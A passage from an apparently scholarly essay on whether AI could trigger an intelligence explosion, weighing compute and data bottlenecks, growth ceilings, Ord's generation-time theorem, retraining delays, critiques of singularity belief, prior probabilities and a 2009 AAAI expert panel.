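They dismissed bandwidth between machines as a limit because research divides into many separate problems. They also dismissed the speed of light, because nerve signals are so slow that a machine could think a thousand times faster than a brain before lightspeed delays mattered. That argument still looks right. They allowed that bandwidth inside a single machine might become a limit, and it has, since moving data between memory and processor often determines how fast a large language model runs.

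The remaining possible bottleneck is the speed of experiments. The two men observed that companies complain that scientists are scarce and expensive, but not that natural processes are slow. They argued that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run short of scientists just as experiments reached their highest possible speed. They concluded that extra scientists would find quicker methods, perhaps by replacing one slow experiment with many tiny ones. The blog Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2013) called this the most interesting chapter in the volume but still expected slow experiments to be an important limit.

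The reviewer's argument was stronger. A sensible laboratory divides its budget between staff and equipment so that a little more of either would help equally, so it is no coincidence that both are scarce. Extra scientists would surely speed up the work somewhat, but faster thinking also helps the team that spends half its time waiting, and that team can never more than double its old speed.

In his comment on Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter, the futurist Peter Bishop questioned their assumption that the AI would understand its own design. People don't understand their own brains, and they might build an AI without understanding it either, especially if it were a neural network. He also noted that we have only one presumed case of an intelligent species creating another intelligence, which took some 50,000 years. He thought further development was likely but left open whether it would be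 explosive.

Bishop was right about neural networks. The companies that train the leading models understand only partly how those models work. But this hasn't stopped progress, because researchers can change how they train a network and measure whether the result is better. Improvement by trial and error doesn't require self-understanding, but it takes many trials, each of which uses computing power.

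### Computing power for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models it released. If AI systems took over the thinking involved in research, they would compete with experiments for the same computers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily thinking can replace experiments. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over these years. If companies responded by buying much more computing per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. With this approach, they estimated σ at 2.58, which is well above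 1 and implies no bottleneck.

They then tried a second specification, because useful experiments may have to grow as models grow. The relevant input may therefore be the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, which they measured by dividing research compute by training compute. This specification gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

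The two results conflict because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages, but the largest models need eight times as much of it. A full-sized experiment then costs four times as much. If a company spends a larger share of its budget on computing, economists can interpret this either as buying more computing because it got cheaper or as paying more for experiments the company can't do without.

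Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This puts training compute on both sides of their second equation, so the second estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

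In their model, if σ is above 1, AI progress accelerates whenever returns to research exceed 1, as before. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if discoveries make later ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would have produced an explosion. At exactly 1, the need for computing weakens the feedback loop but doesn't block it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculate that because about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing, the returns from adding AI researchers alone are a third of the usual estimates, so a figure of 1.4 would become about 0.5.

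Davidson thinks these models leave out an important effect of better algorithms, which let the same computers run more experiments on AI models of a given ability as well as more AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, both inputs double, and so does research effort, even if neither input can replace the other at all. The condition for acceleration is then the same as before, that returns exceed 1.

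A sceptic can answer that experiments at a fixed level of ability are not enough, because the companies' largest models keep improving. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck, but weaker evidence that a fixed stock of computers would be enough, because total computing and the number of researchers both rose steeply over the same period.

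He is also sceptical of borrowing estimates of σ from other industries. A common estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would cap AI research at about five times its present speed. Such studies compare ratios of labour to equipment that differ by perhaps a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers rather than the effect of making workers smarter. One commenter on the post imagined an AI field with a single slow researcher. Using the same kind of formula, that researcher could have calculated that billions of superintelligences would speed up progress only about fourfold, but today's companies have already far exceeded that speedup.

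Bob mistakenly assumed that his computers and his own labour were in balance. We can't be sure that ours are, and nobody has tested the formula at such extremes. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software alone could deliver the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. Ho and Whitfill suggest a more direct test that would give researchers different computing budgets at random and compare how much each group discovers.

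### Improvements that need large models

Historical estimates of software progress may also include gains that came from larger computers. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together, the inventions they tested made training only about eight times as efficient at the smallest scale. Adding published estimates for those they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100 times.

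Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The more important was replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved, and by extrapolation it reached 352-fold at the scale of 2023. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct.

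A company whose stock of computers stopped growing would keep the gains available at its current scale but lose those that come from growing. It might also find new ideas harder to recognise, because an invention that greatly improves large models may look mediocre or even harmful in small ones. A researcher who can run only small experiments might therefore discard it.

AI researchers might get round this by training a series of small models, measuring how the benefit changes with size, and extrapolating. The study is some evidence that this works, because the transformer's growing advantage was already visible in models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). But the transformer was known beforehand to be the winning design. Someone choosing among a thousand new designs would not have that knowledge, and a small error in the measured trend becomes very large when the trend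 is extended to models thousands of times bigger.

The 352-fold figure depends on this sort of extrapolation, so it is uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues also ended their analysis at 2023 and didn't study reinforcement learning, which has since produced much of the progress in reasoning.

### Data, people and power

Training data could be another bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues mention a carefully filtered collection of web text whose makers claim it makes training ten times as efficient. Ho and Whitfill write that they might think a software explosion less likely if most software progress came from better data. This would make sense if the data had to come from people or from events in the world, since faster thinking wouldn't produce such data any sooner.

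AI systems can do some of this work themselves. They can filter text, write new examples and invent problems with answers that a computer can check. There is strong evidence that this works in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed no human examples to learn Go. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research suggesting that most improvements in algorithms come from getting more out of the same data. But Ord points out that existing data contain little of the knowledge that people can't put into words or that is specific to their own situation. An AI system might learn such things on the job, but no faster than the work itself proceeds.

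People might be a bottleneck if AI systems can do most but not all research tasks. Standard growth models leave this out because they just add up research labour. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, in such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

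In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many complementary tasks, and AI can do a share α of them. With unlimited AI labour and σ at his value of 0.61, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, and research goes faster by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − α)^2.56

In this model, the limit on the speed of research is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do nine-tenths. People therefore always limit how fast research can go, but the limit rises quickly as their share of the tasks shrinks. Progress can accelerate even if research is never fully automated.

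An explosion occurs only if AI systems take over the remaining tasks fast enough and efficiency improves fast enough to supply labour for all the tasks they can do. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return that has to exceed 1. He estimates the first at 3.45 and the second at 1.07, though both have wide ranges that extend below 1. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations, and in 80 per cent of them efficiency was the tighter limit.

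This result is encouraging for people who expect AI labour to get round the human bottleneck, but it depends on the strong assumption that the last few tasks are no harder to automate, in proportion, than the first ones. If choosing which idea to pursue is a different kind of skill from writing code, the human share might shrink quickly for years and then stop, and data from those years would not show that it was about to stop. The model also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so the figure of 49 per cent doesn't allow for the other bottlenecks.

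Chips and electricity are another possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 400, and they warn that power, capital or the size of the economy may stop this growth. A software explosion by definition needs no new chips, but if new algorithms help mostly at larger scale, a shortage of chips or power stations would slow software progress as well.

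The usual reply is that AI systems would expand the supply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that rapid technological progress would bring about an "industrial explosion", in which physical production also accelerates. It also models research in general as a mixture of thinking and physical inputs, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because about 70 per cent of research spending goes on labour. With physical inputs fixed, a thousand times as much thinking would raise research effort 126-fold. AI research depends far more on equipment. With the weight of one-third that Ho and Whitfill use, the same increase would raise effort only tenfold.

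The evidence for an industrial explosion is mostly that people already overcome shortages of chips and power by designing more efficient chips and building new factories. AI systems could help with both. But power stations and chip factories take years to build, so this evidence is more convincing about the long run than about the first year or two after AI systems take over research.

### Where growth would stop

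A bottleneck slows growth until somebody supplies more of the missing input or finds a substitute. A ceiling is a level that growth can't pass. Ord also separates ceilings from limits on the rate of growth, such as a minimum length for each round of improvement. Under a rate limit, AI systems could keep getting better indefinitely at a steady pace.

The highest ceiling on his list is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose some unfair games, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. The next ceiling is the limit of what intelligence can achieve with given resources. Our solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding to the others would be slow.

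Particular technologies have lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same chip. Training data also impose a ceiling if some skills can't be learned from any available data. Ord adds that flaws in the AI system that started the growth in intelligence might stall it before it reaches any of these ceilings.

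Individual parts of the system can also hit ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues note that if code already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. AI systems might improve several such parts very quickly and then run out of easy gains, so progress would look like the start of an intelligence explosion and then slow down.

Growth must stop somewhere, as Modis argued, but it can be explosive before then if the ceiling is high. Suppose a system's capability starts at 1 and can't exceed a million, and its growth rate falls in proportion to how much of that range it has used up. When its capability reaches 1,000, it is still growing 99.9 per cent as fast as it would with no ceiling. A ceiling that high leaves ample room for machines to go far beyond human intelligence, as Good's argument requires.

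A ceiling on intelligence would refute the argument only if it were close to the human level, and Chalmers found a ceiling that low implausible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software efficiency could improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, or at least a factor of a million, after AI systems take over AI research. But this range is a judgement, and a million times as many AI researchers of the same ability might still fail at problems that require greater ability.

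The lower ceilings may also be temporary. If neural networks reached their limit, AI systems could look for another approach, and growth might resume after a pause of unknown length. Two intelligence explosions that began with different technologies could therefore end at very different levels. For this reason, Ord warns against assuming that any resulting system would be perfectly rational or know everything.

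## How long each round of improvement takes

How fast machines approach any ceiling depends partly on how long they take to build each better version. Ord calls the time for one full round of improvement the generation time. He borrows the term from fields such as the study of populations, where it means the average age of parents when their children are born. Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion leave out generation time, and he argues that this makes infinite growth look easier than it is.

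The clearest example is a speed explosion, in which faster computers do the research that makes computers faster still. Suppose AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The new computers run the same AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. Later doublings take six months, three months, and so on, like those of the hyperbola in the first table. The computers would therefore be infinitely fast after four years. From the AI researchers' perspective, every round would still take two years.

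Ord takes this example, in simplified form, from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that human computer scientists would keep working while society spent a fixed sum each year on AI computers that joined them. His two equations are

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = kc

Here c is the size of the computer science community, both human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly budget, and k is 0.173, which halves the price of computing every four years if the community doesn't grow. A budget of R = 1 could buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Solomonoff calculated that with this budget, c would reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the budget it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about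 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices soon matter more than the budget.

Solomonoff didn't believe the growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinite results usually mean the equations have broken down, and that his result depended on computing continuing to get cheaper at the same exponential rate, which in the past had required radically new technologies. But he thought the artificial community could very probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

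His equations also assume that each doubling takes the same amount of work, but chip research got harder. Effort rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed about 15 per cent more work than the one before. In the simplified version, this would change the rounds from 2, 1 and 0.5 years to about 2, 1.15 and 0.66, and the infinity would arrive after 4.7 years instead of four. Rising difficulty at that rate does little to stop a speed explosion.

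### Moravec's threshold

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much faster new knowledge has to make computers for growth to reach infinity. He began by assuming that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite within a finite time.

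He called the assumption "surely too optimistic", because a new discovery often makes an old one obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, so he tried weaker assumptions. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, growth again reaches infinity. This could happen if both the speed of each computer and the number of computers were proportional to knowledge.

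Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between these cases. He found that if x starts at 1 and dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n), x becomes infinite at time n. With an exponent of 1.1 this takes 10 units of time, with 1.01 it takes 100, and with exactly 1 it never happens.

The same boundary appears when we count rounds instead of doublings. Suppose the first round takes two years and the computers in round n are n times as fast as those in the first. The rounds get shorter, but their total time has no finite limit, like that of the earlier series of doublings with no finite total. About 80 rounds fit into the first ten years and about 12,000 into the first twenty. If the computers are instead n² times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, about 12 weeks and so on, and the whole infinite series takes 3.3 years.

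### A minimum length for each round

A speed explosion requires rounds to get shorter without limit. Suppose instead that every round takes at least three months, because a factory needs that long to make and install new chips however fast the designers think. The first four rounds still end at year 3.75. The fifth would have taken six weeks but now takes three months, as does every later round. At year 4, when the computers would otherwise have become infinitely fast, they are 32 times as fast as at the start. By year 5, nine rounds are complete and the computers are 512 times as fast. After that, speed rises sixteenfold every year, which is very rapid but only exponential.

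When each round of improvement takes a fixed time, larger gains per round can speed up growth but cannot make capability infinite in a finite time. Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to a capability A that starts at 1. A is then 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and more than three million after five. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. But A remains finite, because any finite number of years contains a finite number of rounds and each round adds a finite amount.

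The corresponding equation in continuous time, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the version with yearly rounds has only reached 2. The equation assumes that every gain, however small, starts to contribute at once, like interest that a bank adds to an account at every instant. The table shows the value after one year of an account that pays 100 per cent interest and of a capability that grows at a rate proportional to its square.

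| Gains take effect | Bank account | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Once a month | 2.61 | 6.86 |
| Continuously | 2.72 | Infinite |

When a process moves in steps, a continuous equation is still a good approximation if growth is exponential, but it can be badly wrong if growth is faster than exponential.

Ord states the requirements for an infinity as a theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Then A has a singularity if and only if

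ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

For A to pass every finite level in a finite time, the lengths of all the rounds must have a finite sum, and total improvement must have no upper bound. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. If the round lengths don't have a finite sum, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. If total improvement has a bound, A never passes it. If both requirements hold, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and carry A beyond every finite level.

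Doing very well on one requirement doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, round n has length 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it is 2 after one round, 8 after two, 2,048 after three, and a 620-digit number after four. It never becomes infinite, because the total length of the rounds, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. In his opposite example, round n has length 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, because the round lengths have a finite sum while the gains add up without limit.

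If we measure the rounds in years, the singular process adds only 10 to A in the first nine and a half years and needs about a century to reach infinity. The other process never reaches infinity, but it produces its 620-digit number in just over two years, so it is far more worrying for anyone concerned about dangerous machines. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a model that predicts an infinity, but a poor guide to how much machines could improve in a few years. To estimate that, we need to know both the minimum length of a round and the largest gain it can bring.

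The theorem also changes which kind of growth we should expect. If rounds have a minimum length, super-exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. Among continuous equations, such growth is a narrow exception, like Ord's earlier example of A log A, which Moravec had found in a slightly different form.

### From chip factories to prompts

In practice, rounds of improvement vary greatly in length. As rough illustrations, Ord suggests that it takes decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, and months to design better pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Improving a scaffold, the software that supplies a model with prompts and tools, might take seconds.

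Post-training, in which developers adjust a pre-trained model's behaviour and improve particular skills, usually takes much less time than pre-training. Forethought noted in the article on software explosions discussed earlier that post-training was taking longer and becoming more important for developing capabilities.

The shortest loops affect only a small part of the system. Ord imagines an AI agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold while the model inside stays the same. It might find some improvements, but he thinks it would soon run out of them. A better scaffold can help a model use what it has learned, but the scaffold can probably add only so much. Developers could still combine many fast scaffold improvements with slower model improvements, and each better model might make another series of scaffold improvements possible.

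Starting more projects at once doesn't shorten the generation time either. Children are born every day, but a human generation still takes decades. Similarly, a company that starts a training run every week will release models more often, but each run begins with the researchers and methods the company has that week. If a run takes three months, its results can't improve any run that starts during those three months.

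### The need to retrain

Developers have usually needed a new and lengthy training run to make a much more capable model. If each generation of automated researchers takes months to train, faster thinking between training runs may not help much. In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether this delay could block a software explosion.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which its author Tom Davidson describes as a rough research note, examines whether training time would prevent software progress from accelerating. Training a leading model then took about three months. Davidson estimated very roughly that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double five times before software research went twice as fast. With retraining, developers must also halve the training time to double the pace of the whole cycle.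 One more doubling of efficiency would let them train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The cycle therefore needs six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

Retraining matters more if acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of efficiency were otherwise enough to double the pace of research, retraining would mean that two doublings were needed.

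Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model in which AI has just taken over all AI research and algorithms improve about ten times as fast as they did in 2025. It calculates how long software efficiency would take to reach infinity. The table's rows differ in how many doublings of efficiency it takes to double the pace of research, and progress also starts faster in the last row.

| Doublings needed | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
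|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

These delays far exceed 20 per cent because the spreadsheet starts with long training runs. The simpler argument assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, so training is already quick by the time AI takes over the research. Davidson concludes that retraining would slow a software explosion but not stop it. He also concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless runs have already become much shorter or improvements that need no retraining are large.

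The table is weaker evidence against the original objection than it seems, because the version with retraining doesn't train any AI from scratch. Half of the computing power goes to continually training the existing AI, and this training immediately makes it a more productive researcher. The model therefore has no minimum generation time, which is why it can reach infinity. If developers had to finish a 30-day run before gaining anything from it, the infinity would disappear by Ord's theorem, though progress could still be very fast.

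Eth and Davidson, in the earlier Forethought article, reply that training runs can keep getting shorter. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a developer might use a factor of 3 to shorten the run and the remaining factor of 10 to improve the model. If this happened in every generation, runs would take 60 days, 20 days, about a week, about two days and so on, for a total of 90 days. They also point out that developers partly choose how long a run lasts. When software improves quickly, developers have a strong reason to prefer short runs, because a model that takes months to train will be out of date before it is finished.

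This shows that three months isn't a fixed minimum. Eth and Davidson also suggest that training time could eventually approach zero as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, but that doesn't follow. Runs could take 60, 45, 37.5 and 33.75 days, for example, and keep getting shorter in the same pattern without ever falling below 30. Ord expects training times to reach some minimum like this. The objection therefore makes infinite growth implausible, but it doesn't rule out a period of rapid acceleration while runs are still getting shorter.

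### Four phases

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI does more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth accelerates. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling.

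Suppose each round doubles capability. The first round takes a year, and each later round is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, until the rounds reach a minimum of one month. The first 24 rounds take a little over nine years. Capability then doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year, until it nears the ceiling. Without the minimum, capability would reach infinity at the end of year 10.

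Someone who measured every round perfectly for the first nine years could not tell which of these would happen, because the two histories are identical until the minimum takes effect. Measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth is singular without strong assumptions about how it will continue. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. The measure could keep growing this way forever without becoming infinite.

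Small errors also make a large difference near the threshold, and nobody can measure returns to AI research to within 1 per cent. Ord still treats a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but says we should also look at whether the exponent is rising or falling and how far the generation time can shrink. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This would help because engineers can look for the steps that are hardest to shorten before growth reaches them, which they can't do from a growth curve alone.

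Rapid progress could be dangerous even if the rounds stopped getting shorter almost immediately. Ord considers a constant tenfold speed-up, which would change capability at time t from A(t) to A(10t). The curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring what is now a decade of progress. If two companies three months apart both sped up tenfold, the gap between their systems would grow to what is now two and a half years of progress. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaced it.

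Solomonoff imagined a larger speed-up, with a scientific community a hundred times the size of the one in 1985. He asked readers to suppose that relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers had all arrived in a single year, though each might take a person years to understand.

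## Expert opinion, the burden of proof and the charge of faith

Solomonoff asked his readers to imagine decades of inventions arriving in a single year. Some critics think people who expect such things are relying on faith. In the volume by Eden and colleagues, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello call belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning that people hold it with little or no evidence, though they don't claim it is false.

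They discuss events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time, such as the miracles of Christianity or the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people. On their account, a rational person can believe in such an event if a logically valid argument supports it and each premise is at least probable. Direct perception would also justify belief, but nobody has perceived a superintelligent machine. The case therefore depends on the argument that Good gave and Chalmers set out in numbered steps, and they allow a full century for its prediction to come true.

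The argument is valid, so they attack its premises, chiefly the first, that people will create human-level AI. This isn't certain, because one can consistently suppose that the human mind computes things no ordinary computer can, and it isn't beyond reasonable doubt, because that supposition might be true. Observation in 2012 didn't support the premise either, because a toddler used language better than any machine and no program could do a beginner's programming exercises. They infer from this that the premise isn't even probable, but concede that the inference "isn't much of an argument". They add that advocates never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence, apart from its speed.

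The futurist Michael Anissimov replied that decades of cognitive science support the view that the brain does ordinary computation. He thinks people who deny this start from a feeling that humans are special and then look for arguments. Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that to plan for the future we have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. His minimal definition of superhuman intelligence was a machine that can pass for a person in conversation, running at much higher speed. He welcomed the programming exercises as a milestone and guessed that the computers of 2012 could already do them.

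Language models have since passed this milestone and converse far better than a toddler. So the kind of observation that Bringsjord and his co-authors used against the first premise now supports it. It provides much less evidence about the third premise, that superhuman machines would lead to superintelligence, which they barely discussed.

Their test of rational belief is also poor. Suppose each of Chalmers's three premises has a probability of 60 per cent, given the ones before it. All three are probable, so belief in the conclusion passes the test, even though the argument gives the conclusion a probability of only about 22 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 22 per cent and prepares accordingly isn't relying on faith, but the test doesn't cover this person because it applies only to people who believe the conclusion.

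### Hopes of immortality

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who also wrote for the volume, instead criticises people who hope to survive death as software, including Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler. She finds close parallels with religion. The medieval rabbi Maimonides taught that nobody on earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come, and Bostrom has written that posthumans will feel a bliss beyond human feelings. Moravec and Tipler expect future machines to resurrect the dead by simulating them. Proudfoot asks where the machines would get the information to do this and why they would do it.

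The hope depends on the idea that a person is a pattern of information, so that anything with the same pattern is the same person. But if two computers ran your pattern, both copies would be you, and so they would be the same person as each other, even if they were in different cities and had never met. Kurzweil keeps the theory even though he concedes that a copy made during his lifetime wouldn't be him, and Proudfoot calls this faith.

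Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, agrees that these hopes borrow from religion, but he considers the puzzle about copies nitpicking. In his view, personal identity is vague in ordinary life and depends on continuity. Someone who gradually replaced parts of their body with electronics could remain the same person, but a simulation built decades after someone's death could not be the person who died.

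Even if Proudfoot is right about all this, machines might still design better machines. Someone can expect an intelligence explosion and also expect to die in it without contradiction. Her criticism is relevant to growth mainly where she discusses Bostrom's claim that AI would think more than a hundred times faster within fourteen years of reaching the human level. He assumed that speed doubles every two years, which gives a factor of 128. Proudfoot replies that Moore's law is about chips and doesn't imply that machine thought will speed up equally. Her objection is reasonable, though a given program does run faster on a faster chip.

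She also suggests that the singularity appeals to people because it relieves their fear of death, but says in a note that this doesn't make the hypothesis false. People's motives for believing in it have no effect on the returns to research. Modis's complaint that Kurzweil's followers practise "pseudo-science" is more relevant, because he lists faults that anyone can check, such as imprecise definitions and missing estimates of error.

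Motives matter when we have to take someone's word. We can check Kurzweil's chart of computers without knowing whether he fears death. But when he is confident in a date that depends on his own judgement, his hope of living to see it is a reason for caution. Anissimov's remark about people who think humans are special has the same limits. It may explain why someone likes an argument, but it doesn't refute the argument.

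### What makes a claim extraordinary

Thorstad makes a more careful demand for evidence. He argues that the singularity hypothesis is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means that the claim has a low prior probability, which is its probability before we consider the specific evidence for it. Under Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

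Bayes' rule multiplies a claim's prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim that starts with odds of 1 to 999 therefore needs a ratio of 999 to reach even odds. Thorstad's principle follows from this rule, so the question is whether the prior is as low as he thinks.

He considers it low because the growth would be so unusual. Exponential growth through many orders of magnitude has happened before, as when chip capacity grew about three-million-fold in 43 years. Hyperbolic growth on that scale would be much stranger, and so would a machine that is as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice.

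To estimate the prior, we have to choose a reference class, a set of past cases to compare the claim with. Hanson's history of the world economy contains two large jumps in the growth rate, one with the arrival of farming and one with industry. The table shows three ways to estimate the chance of another such jump within a century. The last two columns give the likelihood ratios needed to raise that chance to 10 per cent and 50 per cent.

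| How we count past jumps | Prior chance in a century | Ratio to reach 10% | Ratio to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in two million years | 0.01% | About 1,100 | About 10,000 |
| Two in the last 10,000 years | 2% | About 5 | 49 |
| One after every seven to nine doublings of output | Over 50% | None needed | None needed |

The third row's figure is so high because hunting lasted for about nine doublings, farming for about seven, and industry has now had a similar number. All three rows use the same history, but two jumps are too few to establish whether to count in years or in doublings. "Extraordinary" may therefore mean a chance of one in ten thousand or about one in two.

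These figures are for any jump in economic growth, and an intelligence explosion is only one possible cause. Other reference classes also seem relevant. For example, nearly all past predictions that ordinary history was about to end have failed, which suggests a low prior. But no reference class contains a case in which people could copy researchers as they copy files, and the argument depends on that ability.

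The prior also depends on which hypothesis we are judging. Almost any explosion that took machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice would include a period of rapid and dangerous progress. The weak hypothesis claims only such a period, so it is the more probable one, and Thorstad's demand has less force against it.

### Evidence and precaution

People may have good reason to take precautions against something they don't believe will happen. Suppose an intelligence explosion would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A reporting rule for AI companies costs one unit and would reduce the loss by 5 per cent, or 50 units, so it is worth having if the chance of an explosion is above 2 per cent. A long halt to research costs 100 units and would halve the loss, so it is worth having only if the chance is above 20 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the evidence needed to justify a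 precaution depends on its cost and how much it would reduce the loss.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for early action because decades of technological progress might be compressed into years or months, and governments that waited for proof would then have little time to use it. But preparation can also draw money from other causes. Thorstad notes that the singularity hypothesis helped move charitable money away from global health and towards preventing AI catastrophes. If a large imagined loss justified spending however small its probability, donors would have to fund protection against any disaster that someone described as bad enough. Advocates therefore still need to provide evidence that an AI catastrophe is much more likely than an arbitrary disaster.

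### What would count for and against

Eden and colleagues wanted a falsifiable conjecture. The hypotheses in this debate need different tests.

| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Growth rates rise for decades across a list of technologies fixed in advance | Growth rates on that list stay level or fall |
| Unforeseeable break | Forecasts get worse in fields where machines have overtaken people | Forecasts in those fields stay as accurate as before |
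| Weak intelligence explosion | As AI takes over AI research, software efficiency doubles faster and faster without more staff or computers | AI does nearly all AI research for several years and progress doesn't speed up |
| Strong intelligence explosion | Rapid growth continues through many generations beyond the human level | Growth fades soon after machines pass the human level |
| Singular growth | Each round of improvement is much shorter than the last, with no minimum in sight | Rounds settle at a minimum length |

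We can test the first hypothesis with existing records and begin to test the second in games such as chess, where programs' victories over people remain easy to predict. The last row uses Ord's result that singular growth requires the generation time to approach zero rapidly.

The weak intelligence explosion is harder to test early. If AI did a quarter of research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research overall would go only a third faster, and ordinary variation in progress could hide that. A lack of visible acceleration would therefore be weak evidence against the hypothesis. If AI did nine-tenths of the work, the same calculation gives a tenfold speedup, so a lack of acceleration would be much stronger evidence. Nobody could confirm the strong hypothesis until machines were already far more intelligent than humans, which is too late for a government deciding whether to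 prepare.

### What experts have said

Without a decisive test, many people rely on expert opinion. In 2008, Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading AI researchers. After months of discussion, they met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Horvitz and Bart Selman, the panel's chairs, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over AI. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Some members also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and estimate how likely its different versions were.

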